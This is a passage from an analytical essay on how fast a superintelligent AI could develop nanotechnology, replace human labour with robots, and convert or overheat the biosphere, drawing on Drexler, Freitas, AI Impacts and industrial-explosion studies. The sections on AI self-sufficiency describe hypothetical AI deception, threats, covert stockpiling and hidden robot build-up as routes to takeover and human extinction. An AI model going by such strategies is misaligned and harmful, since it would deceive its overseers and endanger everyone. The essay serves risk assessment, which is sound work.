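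*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, defends Drexler's approach. One of his designs is a gear made of about 3,500 atoms, fewer than in a molecule of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. He also sketched a robotic arm that would need millions of atoms, and others later designed a similar one with 2,596. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that Drexler calculated cautiously. But the smaller arm is still only a design, and using fewer atoms doesn't make it easier to put each one in the right place.

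Calculations of this kind have been right before. One example in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space. The first rocket got there 41 years later. His equations correctly identified what was possible but left out most of the work needed to achieve it. Epoch AI warns that its examples are selected successes, and that the full record of such predictions may look worse.

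Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger argument is that nature already has molecular machines. Algae are solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, that can copy themselves in less than a day. Every cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Some of those proteins help make other materials, such as bone. So physics doesn't forbid tiny machines that reproduce or follow instructions, and an AI could start from this machinery rather than invent everything from scratch.

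Yudkowsky and Soares also expect engineers to outdo nature. Evolution can only make small changes that are immediately useful. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck and back up, because its path evolved in ancestors with short necks and was never rerouted. Proteins mostly hold their shape through weak forces, and Yudkowsky and Soares think machines with stronger bonds throughout could be far tougher and faster.

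The blogger bhauth disputes this in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Bones contain calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. Growing diamond requires highly reactive molecules, which chemists can produce only in extreme conditions and large containers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, can't keep those molecules stable long enough. If this is right, the absence of diamond bones doesn't show that evolution missed an easy improvement. Evolution has also produced strong materials where they were useful, such as spider silk, which can be stronger than steel of the same thickness.

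This is a serious problem for a route that starts with proteins and ends with diamond, but less so for the general idea, because an AI could use some other material. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he had mostly stopped specifying diamond-like machines and now spoke of "covalently bonded" ones, meaning held together by strong chemical bonds. But that term covers a huge range of substances, including the molecules in every living thing. The change makes his claim harder to refute, but it also makes it harder to estimate how long construction would take, because the claim no longer identifies a machine that anyone could plan to build.

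### Working with single atoms

Attempts to build things atom by atom have gone slowly. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had both worked on the theory of molecular machines, helped start the Nanofactory Collaboration. They hoped to mass-produce tools for assembling diamond by about 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all the project's members were theorists. Its one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. Diamond damages the microscope's fine tip, which is slow to restore. The team switched to silicon and had more success.

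The project's simulations show the limits of theory without experiments. In one, a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed in four out of five trials. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the same tool succeeded every time. The team couldn't do the experiment on diamond that would have shown which simulation was right. A superintelligence might have spotted the better calculation, or found a tool for which both methods agreed, but it could hardly have known from theory alone how the tip of a particular microscope would wear.

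In 2023 Moriarty said that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off, and that nobody had yet used such a probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. Researchers have since made progress on silicon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Kirby (2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface, arranging them in patterns, and joining them step by step into chains. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, describes adding carbon atoms and removing silicon atoms at chosen positions. So researchers have, without a superintelligence, performed on silicon the basic operation that the earlier project failed to perform on diamond.

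A few chains of atoms are still very far from a machine that can build others. A probe that placed one pair of carbon atoms every second without error could place enough atoms for Drexler's gear in half an hour. A solid cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre wide, about the size of a small bacterium, contains roughly 180 billion atoms and would take the same probe about 2,800 years. A million probes working in parallel could do it in a day, but they would have to be built first. This is why advocates of nanotechnology want the first small machines to help build more of themselves. The time needed to build the first such machine therefore matters far more than the speed of ordinary manufacturing, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

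### Laboratories without technicians

Even an AI with excellent designs would at first depend on human laboratories. Technicians have to order materials, prepare samples and repair equipment, and they can't work a thousand times faster to keep up with the AI. Automation can remove some of the delay. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which its builders described in 2023, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and analyse the results, and software to decide what to try next. In 17 days it attempted several dozen materials and, according to its builders, made most of them, though other chemists disputed whether any were new. The robots can work overnight, but they don't shorten the hours that the powders need in the furnace.

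The A-Lab also does only one kind of chemistry, with equipment that people chose in advance. An AI developing nanotechnology would need different instruments as it learned more, and some might not exist yet. If each new instrument took three months to build and the AI needed four in succession, building them would take a year. With better planning, it could build several at once, though some would turn out to be useless.

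Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology and that testing need not take very long. They don't base their book's argument on this, because they think a superintelligence could defeat humanity without nanotechnology. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks a huge population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. That is 50 to 100 times longer than Yudkowsky's week, but still much shorter than the 30 years in *Contra EY*.

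Epoch AI finds that almost nobody has tried to work out such figures from the engineering. It proposes choosing a specific technology, stating the number of AIs, their thinking speed and the equipment they control, and then estimating how long development would take. For nanotechnology, this would require listing the experiments that depend on one another and the shortest time each could take. The estimate would also have to include the time to build the first automated laboratory, which people would have to build if the AI had no robots of its own.

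## How soon could an AI do without people?

If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop working. Most power stations burn fuel that people extract and deliver, so much of the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, argues that a transformative AI (TAI) with long-term goals has to survive to achieve them, so it has a reason to keep people alive until machines can do every job it relies on. Even if it had a weapon much sooner, the earliest it could kill everyone and survive would depend on how soon robots and factories could replace people.

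Electricity is the most urgent need, but chips may be the hardest to replace. AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip works for five to seven years. The supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated in existence, with a few key firms at each stage, scattered across the world. Much of the knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learned it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. Without that knowledge, robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be able to run a chip factory.

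An AI could practise these skills before it acted. But people would find it much easier to spot an AI making its own chips or running its own grid than to tell whether it was lying about its aims. If it skipped the practice, its future would depend on skills it had never tested.

Molecular nanotechnology would avoid most of these difficulties, because machines that copy themselves from common materials need no human suppliers. That is one reason it appears in so many scenarios of sudden extinction. Full-sized robots that can mine, build and repair would also work, but they would take longer to multiply and be much harder to hide.

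### Ways round the problem

Before it acts, an AI may need only enough of an economy to survive until it can build the rest, and stockpiles could give it a lot of time. Suppose it needed a tenth of the world's AI chips at a time, each chip lasted six years in use, and the others kept well in storage. It could use ten batches in turn, which would give it 60 years to learn to make more.

An AI might not need many robots either. A large data centre employs a few hundred people and a solar farm employs far fewer, so a few thousand capable robots might keep some computers running for years on stored parts. They could salvage motors, wiring and batteries from abandoned cars and factories, and solar panels typically last 25 to 30 years.

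It is less clear that such a group of robots could grow. If each robot made from scrap were a little clumsier than the one that built it, the population would deteriorate, and an early accident could destroy equipment the AI couldn't replace. Chips would remain the biggest difficulty, although an AI might accept methods too slow to be profitable today. For example, it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons, which takes far longer than printing them with light but may need simpler machines.

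One reader of the AI Impacts essay made a similar complaint. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and found the question of how many interesting. But the reader thought the essay did little to answer it, because it never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so missed obvious partial solutions.

An AI could also get people to do the work by deceiving, threatening or paying them. AI Impacts accepts this but expects it to be difficult, because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, in many countries. That may overstate the difficulty, since engineers in those countries already work together for wages, and an AI that controlled their employers could go on paying them. But the workers would have to stay alive until machines could replace them, so their labour would bring extinction closer only by helping to build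 those machines sooner.

People could lose control long before anyone died. An AI would not have to build its robots in secret if companies were eager to buy them. As robots took over more of production, whoever or whatever controlled them could outbid everyone else for land, energy and political influence. The deaths might come decades later, when the machines no longer needed people and had a use for the space people occupied.

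Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people. That makes this case less likely, but AI Impacts acknowledges that some human murderers also kill themselves. An AI could also misjudge its ability to survive without people, or follow the orders of a person who wanted everyone dead. The need for self-sufficiency therefore constrains an AI that plans carefully for the long term, but it isn't a physical limit on how soon people could die.

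### How a robot economy grows

To do more than survive without people, an AI would need industry that could expand without them. Today an extra factory is of little use without extra workers, which factories can't make. If robots could do all the work, factories could produce the robots needed to run more factories.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI could do every job. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and assumes that production methods stay as they were then. Physical output would double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything it produced, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

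Robots could pay for themselves much faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which details the calculation, supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock. It would earn back its price in about six weeks. But it can't produce much without machine tools, buildings, steel and electricity, which take longer to reproduce. The cost of robots therefore has little effect on how fast the economy grows. Even if robots and computing power cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years.

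The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this shift industry by industry, holding people's consumption at its current level. It measures the economy's size by its energy production, because every industry needs energy and the supply is slow to expand.

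| How plants operate | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do today | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Around the clock | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

These times leave out construction delays. If plants ran around the clock, new equipment took half a year to come into use, and half of all output went to consumption, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second would take 2.3 years.

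A simpler model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* shows how much the size of the initial investment matters. Let *K* be the machinery of the robot economy, *g* the rate at which it grows by reinvesting its own output, and *I* the amount that the ordinary economy puts in each year:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *I*

Starting from nothing, the machinery after a time *t* is

*K* = (*I*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

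If *I* is 13% of US national output, roughly what the country now invests in physical capital, the robot economy matches the existing one after about five years. If *I* is only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The 130-fold smaller investment adds only seven years because seven annual doublings make up the difference. Controlling only a small part of the economy would therefore hold an AI back less than one might expect, although it could hardly keep its factories secret for twelve years.

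### What shortens the doublings

The one-year figure is based on production methods that suit human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that changing them could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new inventions. Factories without people need no offices or canteens. Machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner, since lasting 30 years adds little value in an economy that doubles every few months. Some old methods would also become attractive again if robots are cheap. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel.

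As growth gets faster, construction time matters more. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* illustrates this with an economy that makes only one product. Suppose each unit of machinery produces *a* units of new machinery a year, but a new unit takes a time *τ* to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a*e^(−*gτ*)

If the machinery can produce its own equivalent every month, *a* is 12. Without any delay, the economy would double in about three weeks. With a six-month delay, it would double in 2.9 months, and making the machinery twice as productive would reduce this only to 2.2 months.

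The same study lists some steps as impossible to eliminate, such as waiting for concrete to harden or for a new chip factory to reduce its share of faulty chips. Most of these are engineering limits, because they depend on particular materials and methods. For example, builders can sometimes bolt steel together instead of waiting for concrete. One reader of the study suggested building everything in the economy at a smaller scale, because many industrial processes would then run faster. By this reader's rough calculation, workshops at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks.

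Energy also limits how fast production can grow. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it takes to make another panel. Much thinner panels that only had to last a year might do it in about ten days, even counting the energy used to make the equipment that stores and transmits their power. Energy production could then double in a few weeks, even allowing for the factories, although waste heat would eventually become a problem at that pace of growth.

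Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* also expects growth to speed up. At first, AI would raise output by directing human workers. Robot factories would then take over and double about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might double in days or weeks. Growth would speed up partly because manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. The price of solar panels, for instance, has fallen by about a fifth each time the total installed has doubled.

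All of these are estimates of how fast growth could be if robots could do everything, and they don't show that it will happen. When Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, he wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is.

### Fruit flies and chip factories

The idea that machines might double in days comes from biology, including the fruit flies that Davidson and colleagues cite. A fly population can double in a day, even though each fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult, because each female lays hundreds of eggs. If a pair had 400 surviving young within two weeks, the population would grow two-hundredfold, doubling every two days or so. Similarly, factories that take six months to build could double in number every three months if each one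 supplied enough parts for several more.

But the flies depend on food they don't produce, such as the sugar and yeast that people supply in a laboratory or the fruit that trees supply in an orchard. If the food didn't double as well, the flies would soon starve. Robots could likewise multiply quickly for a while using parts from the existing economy, but a self-sufficient robot population also has to expand its own mines, power stations and chip factories.

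A fly's brain grows at room temperature from ordinary food, whereas a chip factory needs extremely pure silicon and equipment from hundreds of specialised suppliers, and takes about three months to make an advanced chip. Fly brains also can't run an AI's software, so doubling their number every day would add nothing to the computing power available for AI research.

The comparison does show that no law of physics prevents something as complicated as a fly from multiplying this fast. *The Industrial Explosion* even treats biological doubling times as an upper bound on speed. One reader rightly objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator. Some algae already double in a couple of hours. Biology shows what is possible, but it doesn't set a maximum speed or a schedule for robots.

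### From 16,000 robots

Growing a robot workforce a thousandfold takes ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A thousand times as many, or 16 million, could work as many hours as about 70 million full-time employees if they ran around the clock, though today's models can't do most of the jobs. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, which would give a thousandfold increase in five years. But Denain and Rivière don't expect this trend to be reliable, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Production of industrial robot arms, a much older business, takes about eight years to double.

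Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. China can build a factory in six to nine months at best, while most Western countries need two years or more. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If humanoid makers got the entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, so outsiders could hardly miss it. Their estimate assumes that people run everything and that robots don't help to build robots, so production could grow faster in a world with superhuman AI.

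Chip factories take longer to build. TSMC began work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. The author replied that chips are a small part of total investment, so an economy could make up for long delays by building more factories at once, but admitted they had not studied the industry in detail.

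An AI trying only to keep itself running might not have to build chip factories, because it could take over existing ones. Roughly two million people work directly in the semiconductor industry. Fewer than half a million robots, working day and night, could match their hours if they had the skills. Suppose that running mines, power stations, chemical plants and spare-parts factories as well raised the number of robots needed to five million. Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly be making that many humanoids a year three years after demand surged. With some time for the robots to learn the work, an AI using known methods might be able to do without people three to five years after robots became capable enough. If it relied on stockpiles and scrap, existing robots might be enough, and it could do without people within months.

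The five million figure is a guess, and the number of robots may matter less than the few jobs they can't do. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could switch to it. But an AI that killed everyone would lose those workers. If only people could repair the machines that print chips, the AI would still depend on them, even with ten million robots.

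## How fast could self-replicating machines cover the Earth before heat stopped them?

The shortest estimates of the build-up phase often rely on a self-replicator that feeds on plants and soil, because it would need no mines, power stations or chip factories. Eric Drexler warned in the 1980s that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario soon called "grey goo".

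Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to replace that phrase with a calculation of how fast self-replicating machines could spread before physics slowed them down. "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem. The calculation assumes that someone could build the machines. Freitas later gave a reason to doubt this in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, where he suggested that the reactions for assembling diamond might be reliable only at about −190 °C.

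### From one machine to the whole biosphere

Freitas starts with a single machine of about 70 million atoms, which weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and 23% of that is carbon. Machines made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms before they ran out of material. If every part of a new machine goes to work as soon as it is finished, the total mass *M* grows from its starting value *M*₀ as

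*M* = *M*₀e^(*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the replication time. The natural logarithm of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ divided by 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ is about 76, so the whole process takes 76 replication times.

Freitas considers 100 seconds a reasonable minimum for *τ*, because a molecular arm performing a million operations a second would need roughly that long to place 70 million atoms. The biosphere would then last 7,600 seconds (just over two hours). If a machine has to be complete before it can start on a copy, growth proceeds by whole doublings, and the 109 doublings required would take about 11,000 seconds (three hours).

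He also tries a replication time of one second, which gives 76 seconds for the entire Earth. He thinks this is probably unachievable, because arms moving that fast would overheat and make too many mistakes.

The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes each, 109 doublings would take a day and a half, yet no bacterium has ever consumed the biosphere. Bacteria can digest only certain things, and only at the right temperature and acidity, so they soon run out of places to grow. To cover the Earth, a population would therefore need to keep doubling without running into such limits, as well as replicate quickly.

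### Travel and scarce elements

Distance limits how fast the machines could cover the Earth. Freitas assumes that isolated machines of this kind could spread no faster than 10 metres a second, about the average speed of the wind. In 7,600 seconds they would get 76 kilometres from where they started and could cover at most 0.004% of the Earth's surface. They would take roughly a month to reach the far side of the planet.

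Crowding slows the spread further. Michael Lorrey (2000) pointed out in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* that machines in the middle of a colony have no raw material left, so only those at the edge can keep replicating. If the edge advances at a constant speed, the colony's area grows with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

But the month-long travel time applies only if the machines spread from one starting point. Travel time falls with the square root of the number of starting points, and Freitas concludes that distance alone does not rule out conversion in less than an hour.

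Scarce elements may matter more. The designs Freitas examined are between 4% and 8% sulphur by weight, whereas the human body, his stand-in for living things in general, is only 0.2% sulphur. Rocks contain even less. A machine that had to wait to gather enough sulphur could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, which would turn two hours into three and a half days. Gathering nitrogen could make copying take up to 19 times as long, and phosphorus up to 13 times. These are engineering limits, since a different design might use less of the scarce elements, and Freitas expects that designers could avoid most of the problem with nitrogen and phosphorus.

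Oxygen would not run short, because burning a mass of sugar equal to all life on Earth would use about 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

### The heat balance

Freitas finds a tighter limit in waste heat. Machines give off heat as they work, and in the long run the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth's temperature settles where

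*P*ₛ + *P*ₘ = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴

Here *P*ₛ is the power arriving as sunlight, *P*ₘ is the heat from the machines, *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* is its temperature in kelvins, *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates. Because the heat radiated is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, a planet that is 1% hotter sheds about 4% more heat.

With no machines, Freitas's figures give Earth an average temperature of 281 K (8 °C). This is lower than the real average of about 15 °C because his model leaves out clouds, ice and greenhouse gases. The model is crude but good enough to show the scale. In it, machines releasing about 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times as much power as humanity uses today, would warm the Earth by 4 °C, to 285 K. Five times as much power would warm it to 300 K (27 °C), and about 37 times as much would warm it to the boiling point of water.

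Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machinery releases 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat, about three times what burning a kilogram of coal does. If the machines replicated every 100 seconds, they would reach the limit for 300 K in less than three hours, at a total mass of 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of the mass of all living things. After that, they could add only a fixed mass each day without raising the temperature further, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

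Faster replication would barely shorten the total time, because heat determines nearly all of it. If replication took an hour instead of 100 seconds, the population would reach the heat limit in about four days instead of three hours, and the rest of the process would take just as long.

Freitas calculates the shortest time for the last doubling at various temperatures. These are some of his results, converted from seconds.

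| Average temperature of the Earth | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 6½ weeks | 4½ days | 1 hour |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

### Twenty months, or forty, or four?

Freitas's best-known result is that conversion would take about 20 months if it warmed the Earth by only 4 °C. He also gives about seven months for a temperature of 300 K, but the two figures don't follow the same rule.

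Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so all the earlier doublings together take about as long as the last. Freitas therefore estimates the heat-limited period at about twice the length of the last doubling, which is how he gets seven months. But his 20-month figure covers only the last doubling. By his own rule, the whole period should be 38 months.

The times may also be too long. The figures in his table imply that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 MJ for every kilogram of life on Earth. That is the heat of the whole conversion, and the last doubling should release only half of it. If the machines instead spread the whole amount evenly over the period, they need 19 months at 285 K and slightly less than four at 300 K. By this calculation, the 20-month estimate is about right and the seven-month estimate is too long.

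The larger problem is that Freitas takes his figure of 100 MJ per kilogram from Drexler, who meant it to apply to the finished product. The finished machines would weigh only 23% as much as the life they replaced, so counting only their weight lowers the total to 1.2 × 10²³ joules. Taking apart the rest of the biomass would also release some heat, but Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would yield only about 10²³ joules. If the machines needed much more energy than that, they would have to get it mainly from sunlight, and the Earth has to shed most of the heat from sunlight whether or not machines use it first.

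| Way of counting | At 285 K | At 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's stated results | 20 months | 7 months |
| Twice the last doubling in his table | 38 months | 7½ months |
| 100 MJ per kg of life consumed | 19 months | 4 months |
| 100 MJ per kg of machine built | 4½ months | 4 weeks |

Freitas calls the analysis crude, and a factor of eight hardly matters to his main conclusion that the process would take much longer than a few hours. But it does matter to anyone who quotes 20 months as the minimum that physics allows, because the time could be less than five months on the same assumptions about the machines.

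### Why the months are an engineering limit

All of these times are proportional to the heat released per kilogram. Drexler's figure of 100 MJ is for methods that make no special effort to save energy. He also argued that a carefully designed process, in which almost every step could run backwards as easily as forwards, might release as little as 0.1 MJ. That would cut every time a thousandfold, from 20 months to about 15 hours and from seven months to about five hours. Freitas reports that Ralph Merkle thought the heat released might approach zero in special circumstances.

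No known design comes near 0.1 MJ. Freitas argues that early machines are unlikely to do much better than living things, which have been evolving towards efficiency for billions of years. Plants take in about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. He also expects a machine that could digest every kind of living matter to be complicated and therefore wasteful.

These are sensible reasons to expect slow conversion, but none of them is a law of nature. Physics limits how much heat the Earth can radiate at a given temperature. The heat released in building each kilogram of machinery depends on its design, so the months-long timescale in Freitas's results is an engineering limit.

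It may be hard to make replication both fast and efficient. Reversible computer circuits waste less energy only if they run more slowly, and the same could be true of reversible assembly. Suppose that waste is inversely proportional to replication time, starting from 100 MJ at 100 seconds. A machine that wasted 0.1 MJ would then take 28 hours to copy itself, and 109 doublings would take four months. Under Freitas's own rule for the heat-limited period, the best compromise at 300 K would be a replication time of a little over an hour, and the whole process would take about 11 days. Nobody knows whether real machines would obey this trade-off, but combining the best figures for speed and efficiency could give a time that no machine can achieve.

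### Where the heat goes first

The balance with space limits steady output, but a single burst of heat could exceed that limit for a while if something on Earth absorbed the excess. Freitas calculates that the oceans and upper crust could absorb 10²³ joules, the energy of the whole biosphere, and warm by only about 0.01 °C. The atmosphere could absorb it too, but would warm by about 20 °C.

The machines would have difficulty shedding their heat because they would sit on leaves and soil, surrounded by still air, which is an excellent insulator. If all the heat stayed in the machines and the matter they were consuming, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000 °C. Freitas also considers a layer of still air one centimetre thick over the whole Earth. Moving the heat through it in 10,000 seconds would require a temperature difference of about 7,000 °C, compared with only about 4 °C over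 six months.

Freitas acknowledges that air that hot would not stay still, but he leaves the effects of wind and convection to later work. So a conversion lasting hours is probably limited by how fast heat can leave the ground, rather than how fast the planet can radiate it. The machines would cook or burn their own food supply long before the planet as a whole became hot. A conversion in two or three hours is therefore very hard to believe unless the machines are extraordinarily efficient, although Freitas's estimate is too rough to give a minimum time.

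### Finney's objections

The programmer Hal Finney replied within weeks on an internet mailing list, in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He praised Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but thought the conclusions were far too reassuring.

Finney first objected to the 20-month figure. Freitas chose a 4 °C limit because it was close to the smallest warming that climate scientists could detect immediately, so the figure assumes that the machines work slowly enough to avoid notice. Finney called this absurd, since people would notice whole cities disappearing without measuring the temperature. Machines with no reason to avoid notice would run hotter and finish sooner. This is a good objection to treating 20 months as a minimum, because the 4 °C limit comes from an assumption about the machines' goals, not from physics.

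Finney also objected to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Freitas's slowest case assumes that giving off little heat is important, yet it uses Drexler's figure for machines whose designers didn't care about heat. That figure also makes the machines less efficient than plants. At 10 MJ per kilogram, which Finney considered only modestly better than biology, the time falls from seven months to about three weeks.

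Freitas concluded that the heat would give people early warning and so allow them to respond. Finney replied that people might notice the problem and still be unable to solve it. One defence Freitas describes would use microscopic machines to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Building it would require far more advanced nanotechnology than building self-replicating machines less efficient than grass, so the defence might arrive too late if the attackers came first.

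In a follow-up message the next day, Finney estimated how much time might pass between detectable warming and disaster. By his calculation, the machines would give off about 70 times as much heat at the boiling point of water as at 4 °C of warming. That is six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes if each takes 100 seconds. His rounding exaggerates the ratio, which is closer to 37 by Freitas's formula, but correcting it removes only one doubling.

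Although the heat output would rise in ten minutes, the Earth would take much longer to warm. Even at the higher output, heating the whole atmosphere to 100 °C would take about two weeks, and the biosphere contains only enough chemical energy to sustain that output for about three days. Finney was right on the more important point, that the heat would have killed everything by the time the machines finished consuming the biosphere. At that output they would release about 2,500 watts on every square metre of land, day and night, two and a half times the strength of the midday sun. The time needed to convert the biosphere is therefore a poor guide to how long people would survive, especially since killing takes less energy than conversion, as Peter McCluskey also argued in reply to Freitas.

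### The same limit for ordinary industry

Waste heat would limit any kind of machine, including the robots and factories of an ordinary industrial explosion. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) estimated that technology could release at most about 10¹⁵ watts of heat without wrecking the climate. That is 50 times the power humanity uses now, or less than six doublings away. It would allow about 10¹¹ kilograms of nanomachines to run at once at a typical power, or ten kilograms for each of ten billion people. The machines in his ecophagy calculation would eventually weigh about 12,000 times as much, so most of them would have to be idle.

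People now use about 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Sunlight delivers 5,474,000 exajoules to the Earth each year, and the Earth absorbs about 70% of it. The absorbed energy is about 6,050 times human energy use, which is between 2¹² and 2¹³ times. Human industry would therefore produce as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun after 12 to 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, this would take less than 13 years.

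Heat could stop the machines before they ran out of fuel. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the supply, the deuterium in seawater, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, would last about four million years even at that rate of use.

How hot would the Earth become? Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a heat balance like Freitas's but adjust it for the light the Earth reflects and the heat its atmosphere traps. If the planet absorbs *F* watts of sunlight per square metre and technology adds *Q*, the warming is

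Δ*T* = *T*₀[(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1]

where *T*₀ is the temperature without the extra heat, about 288 K. Today *Q* is only 0.04 watts per square metre, against about 240 from the Sun, and it warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap nearly 70 times as much heat as that. But five doublings would bring the warming from waste heat to about 0.4 °C, ten would bring it to about 11 °C, and when *Q* equalled *F* it would be 54 °C.

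Balbi and Lingam consider two levels of warming. A rapid rise of 6 °C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and at a rise of about 42 °C the planet could begin to lose its oceans. They conclude that if a civilisation on any Earth-like planet increases its energy use by 1% a year, it would make the planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

Their equation puts the first danger point about nine doublings above present energy use and the second about twelve. When each would be reached depends almost entirely on how long a doubling takes.

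| Doubling time | Where the pace comes from | 6 °C of warming | 42 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | Balbi and Lingam's 1% a year | 630 years | 840 years |
| 4.6 years | Nachtrieb and Smith's 15% a year | 42 years | 56 years |
| 1 year | Binder's automated economy | 9 years | 12 years |
| 2 weeks | Energy systems built for speed | 4 months | 5½ months |

The two-week figure in the last row is the estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* of how fast thin, short-lived solar panels could multiply, although the rest of the economy might not keep up. The essay does not rule out several days for nanotechnology that uses power where it is generated and so needs no long transmission lines.

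Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew 15% a year, compared with 1,000 years at 1%. They take the 15% from the recent growth in AI's electricity use but apply it to all energy use from the start. AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and at 15% a year it would need about 28 years to match the world's present electricity consumption. The 67 years is therefore too short as an extrapolation of AI's growth.

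When doublings take weeks, the temperature would also lag behind the heat output. Even the output that eventually produces 42 °C of warming would take more than two years to warm the oceans by one degree. The air over land would warm much sooner, but the full warming would still come later than the times in the last row, which are for reaching the heat output.

Solar power on the ground would add less heat than fusion or nuclear power, because most of the sunlight a panel collects would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly efficient, perfectly black panels would add only 30% as much heat as the power they deliver. Covering the whole planet with them would warm it by about 27 °C. Real panels waste much of the light they absorb, so they would add more heat for each unit of useful power. Industry that brought in extra sunlight from space would lose this advantage,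 since all that energy would be new to the Earth.

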